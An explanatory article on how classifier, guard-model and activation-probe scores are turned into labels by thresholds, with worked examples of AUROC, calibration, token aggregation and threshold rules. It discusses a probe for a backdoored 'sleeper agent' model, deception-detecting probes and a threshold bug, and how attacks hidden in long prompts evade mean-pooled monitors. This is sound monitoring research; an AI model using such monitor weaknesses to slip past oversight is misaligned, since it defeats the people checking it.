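# How classifier and probe scores come to be read as definite category membership

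## Scores, thresholds and labels

In machine learning, a detector (or classifier) is a program that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Companies that run language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, use detectors to find abusive replies and requests for dangerous help. Researchers use them to look for signs that a model is deceiving its user. Most of these programs compute a number, which a cut-off turns into a label such as "unsafe" or "deceptive", and the people who act on the result often see only the label.

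### Three kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model trained to detect prompts and responses that break a safety policy. Given the message "Write a threatening letter to my landlord", it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as its score. Smaller classifiers do the same job with less compute, and most of what is true of guard models is also true of them.

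While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on those activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that is switched on by a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers ran the model on pairs of short exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted the average activations of the "no" versions from those of the "yes" versions. This gave them a direction, and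 they scored each new input by projecting its activations onto it. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such scores have no fixed range, so an input could score −3 or 40.

The third kind of detector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. Each feature is a learned unit of the SAE that is zero on most inputs and varies in strength when active. Nobody specifies in advance what a feature should stand for. Analysts infer a concept from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Suppose a feature peaks on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and has the value 7 on a new passage. The score is 7, and the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge feature is on". In the JumpReLU SAE, one design that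 Barez and colleagues cover, each feature has a learned cut-off below which its value becomes exactly zero, so whether the feature is "on" already depends on a threshold that no person picked.

### From the number to the label

The score is the number a detector gives an input before any decision. An input that scores at or above the threshold receives the positive label. A label is a category, such as safe or unsafe. People assign labels too, when they make the reference data that developers use to train and test a detector.

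OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free content classifier, includes a sample output that gives both scores and labels for a single frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 and is labelled "true", while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is labelled "false". An overall field, "flagged", is "true". The output does not include the thresholds, so a developer can infer only that the threshold for violence is at most 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

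*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a small filter for prompts in Bangla. The classifier gives each category a score, and the scores add up to 1. If the unsafe category scores 0.43 or more, the system refuses the prompt. If it scores less and no category scores above 0.55, the prompt goes to review. Otherwise the system allows it. These are the experimental cut-offs, and a stricter setting for deployment lowers the first one to 0.35. The experimental setting would therefore allow a prompt that scores 0.40 on "unsafe" and 0.60 on another category, while the deployment setting would refuse the same prompt with the same scores.

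### Counting right and wrong labels

Once a threshold is set, each input has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for 100 invented requests, 20 of which reviewers had marked as unsafe.

| | Detector's label: unsafe | Detector's label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: unsafe | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| Reference label: safe | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
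| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of inputs that really belong to the category, here 20 in 100. "Really" means according to the reference labels, which may be wrong. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real positives that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Both rates measure how often the detector flags inputs whose real category is given.

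A moderator reviewing a flagged request needs the reverse measure, positive predictive value (or precision), which is the share of flagged inputs that belong to the category. Here it is 16 of 24, or about 67%. One flag in three is a false alarm, although the detector wrongly flags only one safe request in ten.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. It exposes detectors that get high accuracy just by giving every request the more common label. A program that called all 100 requests safe would have 80% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than random guessing.

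AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The 20 unsafe and 80 safe requests form 1,600 pairs, and the table shows the order within some of them. Each of the 16 flagged unsafe requests scores higher than each of the 72 unflagged safe ones, so 1,152 pairs are in the right order. Each of the 4 missed unsafe requests scores lower than each of the 8 false alarms, so 32 pairs are in the wrong order. The order within the other 416 pairs depends on scores that the table omits, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. If 320 of those pairs are in the right order, the AUROC is 1,472 / 1,600, or 0.92.

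### Four readings of 0.8

Suppose a detector gives a request a score of 0.8. The score might be a rank, a probability, a degree of membership in a category, or another way of writing "yes".

As a rank, 0.8 means only that the request scored higher than most others, and only if most others scored below 0.8. Squaring every score in the invented example would turn 0.8 into 0.64, but the requests would keep their order and the AUROC would still be 0.92. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that 0.8 is the right number for a request. Scores can also be too concentrated to rank most requests. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found 99.8% of the model's scores at zero or one, which leaves hardly any order among the requests in each group.

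Read as a probability, a score of 0.8 means that 80% of cases with that score are positive. Anyone with enough labelled cases can check this, and a detector whose scores pass the check is calibrated. A detector can rank cases well without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but their confidence scores were less reliable. A probability must also refer to a specific event. In *ProbGuard* (2026), the score estimates the chance that a model will produce an unsafe response if it continues from the text it has written so far.

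Commercial documentation is often less definite. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content of a given kind. An earlier description, which a user copied into the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, used the same word but added that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide still uses "confidence" but omits that warning.

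Read as a degree, a score of 0.8 means that the request is strongly of the kind, in the way that a scalding bath is strongly hot. Google's cloud service for its Gemini models reports something close to this separately from probability. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, each response receives one score for the probability that it is harmful and another for how severe the harm might be. In one example, the prompt asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and asks the model to be as mean as possible. The reply scores 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity. The service divides each scale into four levels and labels both scores "medium". Severity is not quite the same as degree of membership, since a mild death threat is fully a threat, but the example shows that "how likely" and "how much" can have different answers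 for the same text.

Developers can also set that service to use only the probability score, and Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to a related interface, describes blocking content based on probability alone. Its example compares two sentences about a robot, one in which it punches the speaker and one in which it slashes the speaker. The classifier could be surer that the punching sentence is unsafe, even though a reader may find the slashing more violent.

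Reading a score of 0.8 as category membership means treating the request as definitely unsafe. Few people would defend this reading of the bare number, but software routinely applies it. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment sections, gets a toxicity score from an outside service called Perspective and rejects any comment that scores above a threshold, 0.8 by default. It rejects a comment that scores 0.81 just as it rejects one that scores 0.99.

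### Probability and degree of membership

People most easily confuse reading a score as a probability with reading it as a degree, because both run from 0 to 1 and a middle value of either can be taken to mean "somewhat". For example, a score for the borderline request "Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that I can keep them apart?" could be read either way.

Every sender is either under 18 or not, so if a detector that has only the text returns 0.2, the score reflects missing information, and a date of birth would replace it with 0 or 1. But whether a request asks for dangerous information can be a matter of degree. For example, the answer to a request may be both ordinary household safety advice and a list of ways to make poisonous gas. Someone who knows the sender and has read the whole answer may still say that the request asks for dangerous information "to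 some extent, perhaps 0.5", and no document would settle the matter.

The difference is clearer across many requests. If 100 requests each have a 0.2 probability of coming from a minor, about 20 come from minors and 80 from adults. But 100 copies of the cleaning request are all dangerous to the same moderate degree, rather than 50 being dangerous and 50 harmless.

The mathematics of such degrees goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Whereas an ordinary set either includes a thing or excludes it, a fuzzy set gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2002) uses the set of old people as its example. Degrees combine by fixed rules. The most popular rule for "and" takes the smaller value, so two statements true to degree 0.5 give a conjunction true to degree 0.5. Probabilities do not combine this way.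 Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) point out in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that the separate probabilities of sun at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight do not determine the probability of both, because the events may be connected. If each has probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Probabilities also differ from degrees of membership in that they must add up to one over a complete list of mutually exclusive states, so raising one means lowering at least one other. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) makes this point about which states of the world a decision maker should count as possible, but it applies to classifier scores too. Scores that add up to more than one are not necessarily degrees of membership, however. The war-film frame's 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence add up to 1.24, and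 both could still be probabilities, because one frame can belong to both categories.

Peter Cheeseman held that vagueness is uncertainty about what a word means, and that a person's degree of membership in "young" is just the probability of "young" given the person's age. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) accepts this definition of vagueness but argues that it is compatible with fuzzy sets. If every speaker sets a sharp age limit for "young", the degree to which a 35-year-old is young is the share of speakers whose limit is above 35. Even people who work with fuzzy sets disagree about what a degree of membership means. *On modeling vagueness and uncertainty in data-to-text systems through fuzzy sets* (2017) lists similarity, preference and uncertainty as rival interpretations.

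Cheeseman's view matters in practice for detectors. If 50 of 100 reviewers mark the cleaning request as dangerous, then 0.5 is the probability that a random reviewer from the group will mark it so. It is also a fair measure of the degree to which the request is dangerous, provided that the reviewers split because they draw the line in different places. If half of them misread the request, the share is still 0.5, but it measures their carelessness. In both cases, 0.5 is not the probability that the request belongs to some sharp category of dangerous requests that the reviewers failed to see.

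### From reviewers to reader

Such splits are common in the data used to train detectors. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants rated online comments on a scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". They disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, and 39% of the dataset was rated "slightly" or "moderately" toxic. A developer who wants yes-or-no reference labels has to decide where on such a scale "toxic" begins and what to do when raters disagree.

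Suppose that five reviewers see the cleaning request and three of them call it unsafe. The reference label follows the majority, so it is "unsafe". The developer then trains a detector until its scores match thousands of such labels as closely as possible. Later, a similar request scores 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so it is also labeled "unsafe". That label may go to a moderator, a program that suspends accounts, or a researcher counting dangerous requests. It doesn't show the score, the threshold, or the fact that two reviewers disagreed about the earlier request.

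## Where the number comes from in each kind of detector

Guard models, probes and the general-purpose models that some developers use as judges each calculate scores differently. In all three, a step in the calculation can erase differences between inputs before anyone sets a threshold.

### The verdict word of a guard model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, a model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. To get a score from a guard model, developers read the logits of the two possible verdicts at the point where the verdict is due, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and apply the softmax to those two alone. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit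 of "safe", this renormalisation gives

score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

With logits u = 2.0 and s = 0.9, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.46), or 0.75. Logits of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same score because it depends only on the difference between them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used this formula to get probabilities from nine open guard models. The two words whose logits are compared depend on each model's instructions, and may be "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no".

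Renormalising over the two labels discards the probability of every other token. Suppose a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.24 on one input. On another, it gives them 0.03 and 0.01, because it is about to refuse the task and most of the probability is on the word "I". After renormalisation, both inputs have an "unsafe" score of 0.75.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to classify conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes, depending on whether the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The models often refused, so the researchers compared the likelihoods of two prewritten continuations, one for each answer, and applied the softmax to that pair. This gave a score even when the model would have refused to answer.

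The loss is small if the two labels already have nearly all the probability. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, leaving only the label for the model to generate. The probabilities of the two labels then typically added up to almost 1.

Spelling can also change the score. Suppose that a "yes" answer means unsafe, and that the probabilities are 0.20 for "Yes", 0.20 for "yes", 0.30 for "No" and 0.05 for "no". The capitalised words alone give a score of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, but both spellings together give 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53, which is above a threshold of 0.5. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model whose score adds up the variants in this way, counting any of the most probable tokens that contain "yes" or "no". Taken literally, that rule would also count "not" as a "no".

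Many users see only the word the model writes, not these numbers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of models that check other models' reasoning, describes the written verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it. One can still compute an AUROC from the verdicts alone, but most of the ranking is lost because all cases with the same verdict are tied.

### From many tokens to one probe score

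At each layer, a language model has a separate list of activations for each token, so a linear probe starts with one score per token. Real lists have thousands of entries, but a two-entry example shows the arithmetic. If the probe's weights are (2, −1) and the activations at the word "steal" are (3, 2), the token's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The probe then combines the token scores into one number and adds the bias, a constant learned in training. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5.

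In a hypothetical example, each word of the prompt "Tidy this script then steal passwords" is one token, and the token scores are −3, −2, −2, −1, 4 and 1. The bias is −1.5 and the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the results of combining the scores in several ways.

| How the probe combines the token scores | Combined | With bias | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.50 | −2.00 | 0.12 | safe |
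| Maximum | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.92 | unsafe |
| Highest mean of 3 neighbouring tokens | 1.33 | −0.17 | 0.46 | safe |
| Highest mean of 2 neighbouring tokens | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | unsafe |
| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature 1 | 3.79 | 2.29 | 0.91 | unsafe |
| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature 5 | 0.81 | −0.69 | 0.33 | safe |

The mean and the maximum give opposite labels to the same six scores. The third and fourth rows use the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average score in any window of consecutive tokens. A softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Lowering its temperature moves the result toward the maximum, and raising it moves the result toward the plain mean. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens and a temperature of 5. They also tested attention probes, which learn a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts,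 so the token that counts most may not have the highest score.

Developers usually train a probe with one of these methods built in, and the weights adapt to it, but they sometimes change the method afterwards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind involving probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes without very long prompts, then tested them on long prompts that included attacks hidden in whole code repositories. A linear probe that took the mean missed 99.13% of the long attacks and flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts. Another version was trained in the same way, but at test time it took the highest value of a moving average that favours recent tokens. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. On harmless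 conversations about security, its false positive rate was 75.41%, against 8.20% for the mean. Each version had its own threshold, set on short prompts, so these figures reflect the thresholds as well as the aggregation.

A short attack barely changes the mean token score of a long prompt. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, and 50 of them change to +4, the mean rises by less than 0.0003, while the maximum rises by 5. But using the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because every additional harmless token is another chance of a high score. A probe that averaged scores within windows of ten tokens, weighted by attention, and kept the highest average did better on both kinds of error. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

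McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention probes worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The maximum worked almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where single words may have been enough to identify the stakes. The choice of aggregation therefore partly defines the category, because a high mean fits a text that is mostly about attacks, while a high maximum fits one that contains an attack somewhere.

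### Grades from a judge model

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that developers instruct to grade text, for example by rating how dangerous a response is from 0 to 10. A person then sets the cut-off, perhaps at 7.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to make the reference labels for their probes. It rated the stakes of each conversation, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded every conversation with a stakes rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence rating below 8, and the rest became "high-stakes" or "low-stakes". When they labelled some conversations themselves, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But the training and test data both lacked the middle of the scale, so the probes' results are only for conversations that GPT-4o rated as clear-cut.

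A judge's written grade also omits the probabilities the model gave to other grades. Suppose that, for one response, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to grade 7, 0.35 to grade 3 and 0.25 to grade 2. For another response, it gives 0.60 to grade 7 and 0.40 to grade 8. The most likely grade is 7 in both cases, so both responses reach the cut-off. The average grades are 4.35 and 7.4, and only the second would reach it. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that taking the most likely grade discards the shape of the distribution, while the average preserves more of it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average gives better judgments. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared different ranges of scores in *JudgeMoE* and found that the best choice varied with the judge and the dataset.

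Some developers ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open model, to classify texts as safe or unsafe and give a confidence from 0 to 100. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts would be flagged. Without written reasoning, the stated numbers caught 10.0% of unsafe texts on average and none on several datasets, while the probabilities of the verdict tokens caught 30.6%. The two kinds of score mostly ranked texts in a similar order, and the researchers suspect that the stated numbers took too few different values to set the threshold precisely.

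### When reasoning comes before the verdict

Token probabilities can also lose their intermediate values, particularly when the guard model writes out its reasoning first, like the one with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares that model with ResponseGuard, which computes its score in a single pass without writing anything. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores were spread between zero and one and matched its accuracy fairly well.

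Tied scores explain how recall can fall so far. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful responses, and that 30 harmless and 800 harmful ones score exactly 1, the maximum. A threshold of 1 gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, and the threshold can't go any higher. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of only 1% has to let all 830 responses through or flag a third of them at random, which would catch about 27% of the harmful responses. If the 830 scores were all different, the operator could raise the threshold until it flagged only 10 harmless responses, and might still catch most of the harmful ones.

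*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), an earlier study of guards for text, reports a true positive rate of 10.1% for a reasoning guard and 44.8% for a small classifier, both at a false positive rate of 1%. Na points out that rescaling the scores could not close this gap, because the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. This holds as long as different scores stay different, but rounding can make them equal. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in machine learning, stores both 0.999 and 0.99999 as 1. The corresponding differences between the verdict logits, 6.9 and 11.5, would still show which score was higher.

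Both of Na's comparisons involve models that differ in more than their reasoning. Chegini and colleagues ran the same models with and without reasoning, so their results are better evidence that the reasoning itself is responsible. Their fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Overall accuracy was higher with reasoning, but most scores were then below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones.

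The explanation for reasoning's effect is partly conjecture. When a model reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of the verdict token depends on the reasoning already written as well as the input, and after "so this response is harmful" only one verdict fits. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly excludes final answers from its measure of confidence because their tokens can have very high probabilities regardless of how good the reasoning was.

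If this is the explanation, some of the uncertainty may be in which chain of reasoning the model happens to write. Suppose that 70% of the chains it could write about a request lead to "unsafe" and 30% to "safe", and that the model is nearly certain of its verdict once it has written a chain. The average score over many chains would be about 0.7, but any single run would give almost 0 or almost 1. This can account for only a small part of the saturation in the guard that Na compared with ResponseGuard. When Na had that guard write several chains for the same input, two chains led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images, so for most inputs even the average would be close to 0 or 1.

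Na concludes that the verdict is largely settled before the reasoning begins. Chegini and colleagues found that certainty can still grow during the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe", which rose from 9% to 99% for one harmless prompt. It also rose on average across the false positives they examined, though some rise was to be expected because they had selected inputs that ended up with the wrong label. The two findings are compatible because a verdict can stay the same while its probability rises from 60% to 99%.

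Training may add to the effect. Developers train reasoning guards on chains that argue for the correct verdict, so the models rarely see a chain followed by the opposite verdict. In the safety tests by Chegini and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate when the model reasoned and raised it when the model did not. But fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause, because QwQ-32B, which they had not fine-tuned, also had lower recall with reasoning (16.8%) than without it (30.6%).

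Extreme scores do little harm if few of them are wrong. CovidQA tests whether answers are faithful to a supplied text. On this test, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at the default threshold of 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores for each answer raised the share caught to 79.2%.

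## How a threshold is chosen and why it fails to carry over

Most of the results above used either a threshold of 0.5 or one that kept the false positive rate at 1%. Developers also choose thresholds by other rules, and the same detector can flag about a third of harmful inputs under one rule and nearly all of them under another. Every rule depends on a sample of inputs or an assumption about the scores, so a threshold that works on a developer's test data may work badly elsewhere.

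### Common rules

A hypothetical detector makes the rules easier to compare. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 2 for harmful ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Half of the inputs are harmful.

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm is at least 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| Best F1 | 0.84 | 88% | 20% |
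| False positive rate of 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 1% |
| No misses among 1,000 known harmful inputs | about −1.24 | 99.9% | 89% |
| A miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | −0.50 | 99.4% | 69% |

Much classification software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. This makes sense if the score is a probability and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The invented detector's raw scores are not probabilities, but its two curves determine how to convert them. If half of the inputs are harmful, an input with score x has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 2))) of being harmful. This probability is 0.5 when x is 1.

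If the score is not a probability, 0.5 has no special meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect harmful text and chose their thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-written statements. For each classifier, they picked the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates (Youden's J), which also gives the highest balanced accuracy. The thresholds were 0.48 for a classifier built on BERT, 0.37 for one built on GPT-2 and 0.80 for one built on Llama-3.1-8B.

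F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the 100 invented requests at the start, F1 is 32 / (32 + 8 + 4), or 0.73. Developers compute F1 at many thresholds on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and keep the threshold with the highest F1. The chosen threshold depends on how common the category is in those data. If only 1 in 100 inputs were harmful, the best threshold for the invented detector would rise from 0.84 to 2.47. Keeping 0.84 would give an F1 of 0.08, compared with 0.32 at the new threshold.

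To set a false positive rate of 1%, a developer scores a collection of harmless inputs and puts the threshold where only the top 1% reach it. This requires no harmful examples or estimate of how common they are, but it does require enough harmless inputs, and they must resemble the ones the detector will be used on. With only 100, the threshold is the highest score, and even if the sample is fair, there is about a 5% chance that the true false positive rate is above 3%. With 1,000, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The rule also does not control recall, and at this threshold the invented detector misses 63% of harmful inputs.

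A developer who cannot accept any misses may set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful input. Kezins and colleagues tried this on the same 200 records. BERT's threshold fell from 0.48 to 0.13, so it caught 100 harmful records instead of 86, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 59. GPT-2's threshold fell from 0.37 to 0.15, so it caught 100 harmful records instead of 85, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 83. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rules gave a threshold of 0.80, which caught all 100 harmful records with 3 false alarms.

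This rule works only if no future harmful input scores lower than the lowest one so far. Even if future inputs come from exactly the same source, the next harmful one has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100. Among 10,000 more, about 100 would therefore be missed. Kezins and colleagues found such misses when they scored 10,000 harmful records from Toxigen. For all three classifiers, some of these records scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds that had caught every harmful record in the smaller set.

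The researchers also fitted normal distributions to each classifier's internal representations of the 10,000 records and calculated what share of the fitted distribution would score above the threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B the share was 80%, although the same threshold had caught 100 out of 100. For BERT, with a threshold of 0.13, it was 100%, although some of the real records scored below 0.13. These estimates therefore depend heavily on how well the fitted distributions match the data, and the Llama-3.1-8B fit ignored correlations between the dimensions.

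When the threshold is set at the lowest harmful score, collecting more harmful examples usually lowers it, so the detector flags more harmless inputs. With 100 harmful examples, the invented detector's lowest harmful score is typically about −0.5, which gives a false positive rate of about 70%. With 1,000, the lowest score is about −1.24 and the rate is 89%. A single labelling mistake can have the same effect, because a harmless record marked as harmful may have the lowest score.

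### Weighing misses against false alarms

If the score is a probability and the costs of both errors are known, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless input and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the input is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × c_FN. Flagging costs no more than letting it through when

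(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Of the inputs with exactly that probability of being harmful, 20 in 21 are harmless, so the operator accepts 20 false alarms to catch one harmful input. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The formula assumes the probabilities are accurate. If half of the inputs that a detector scores at 0.048 are harmful, the formula will put the threshold in the wrong place. And if nearly all of a guard model's scores are zero or one, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.048 changes hardly any labels.

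A single threshold also works only if each type of error is equally serious for every input. Otherwise, each kind of input needs its own threshold. Missing a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is more serious than missing an insult. The harm from a false alarm can also change with the number of flags. A false positive rate of 69% might be acceptable if a flag only triggers an automatic second check, but a team of moderators reviewing the flags would soon run out of time.

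Even if the weight given to each kind of error stays the same, the raw score that corresponds to a probability of 4.8% depends on the base rate. For the invented detector, that score is −0.50 when half of the inputs are harmful and 1.80 when 1 in 100 are. If an operator keeps the raw threshold from one population for another with a different base rate, it will no longer correspond to the 4.8% that the formula gives.

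For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by a related method that did not require probabilities. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. The researchers wanted almost no false positives on ordinary prompts because real attacks are rare.

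These weights make a rise in the false positive rate ten times as bad as an equal rise in the miss rate. But the false positive rate is a share of ordinary prompts, and the miss rate is a share of attacks. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary, a one-point rise in the false positive rate affects 999 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate. The weights then imply that a single missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a single false alarm, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight.

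The researchers had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1. With that setting, the windowed attention probe described above flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% under the later setting, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%. It also missed 69.61% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, compared with 42.46%. The threshold may not explain all of these differences, since the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept.

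### When every score shifts

A developer sets the invented detector's threshold at 2.33 to get a false positive rate of 1%, and the detector catches 37% of harmful inputs. Someone else then uses it on prompts in a different format, and every score is 1 lower. The table compares this with two other possible changes, with the threshold kept at 2.33 throughout.

| Change in the scores | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
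|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 9% | 0.04% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 75% | 9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Only harmful inputs' scores fall by 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.76 |

When every score falls by 1, the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same, but the detector catches only a quarter as many harmful inputs. A user who had read only the AUROC would have no reason to expect this. Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33 would restore the original rates.

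When every score rises by 1, balanced accuracy improves from 0.68 to 0.83, because the original threshold was much higher than the one that maximises balanced accuracy. The threshold still fails for an operator with a strict limit on false alarms, because the detector now flags nine times as many harmless inputs.

In the last row, the true positive rate also falls to 9%, but this is because the harmful inputs have become harder to tell from the harmless ones. A threshold of 2.33 still gives a false positive rate of 1%, and no other threshold detects more harmful inputs at that rate. A fall in the true positive rate therefore does not by itself show that a threshold has failed to transfer. One also has to check whether the AUROC or the false positive rate has changed.

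An operator can sometimes notice a downward shift in scores without labelled data. If 1% of inputs are harmful, the hypothetical detector flags about 1.4% of all traffic before the shift and 0.14% after it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector should flag about 1% of traffic even if none of it is harmful, so a drop to 0.14% means harmless inputs are scoring lower than before. The operator needs only a fresh sample of harmless inputs to set a new threshold. An upward shift is harder to recognise, because more flags might also mean more attacks.

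### A threshold from pooled tokens

A developer can also get the threshold wrong before any shift occurs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of methods for detecting lies by language models. The earlier team had trained a linear probe for deception, now known as the Apollo probe, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

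The Apollo probe scores each token of a reply and averages these scores to get the reply's score, so a threshold for a 1% false positive rate should be the value that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and took the value that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using each reply's mean, the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

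The two thresholds can differ because long replies contribute more tokens than short ones. Among 1,000 harmless replies, for example, 980 might have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, while the other 20 have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies are 2% of the total, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of replies has to be above 3. But they contain only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 0. A threshold just above 0 would flag 20 harmless replies, twice the intended number, and would also catch every lie with a mean score between 0 and 3.

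Pooling can also make the threshold too high. Averaging smooths out differences between tokens, so if the replies have similar lengths and the token scores vary widely, the top 1% of tokens will usually score higher than the top 1% of replies. The correction lowered the Apollo probe's true positive rate, though, so its original threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the harmless replies used to set it.

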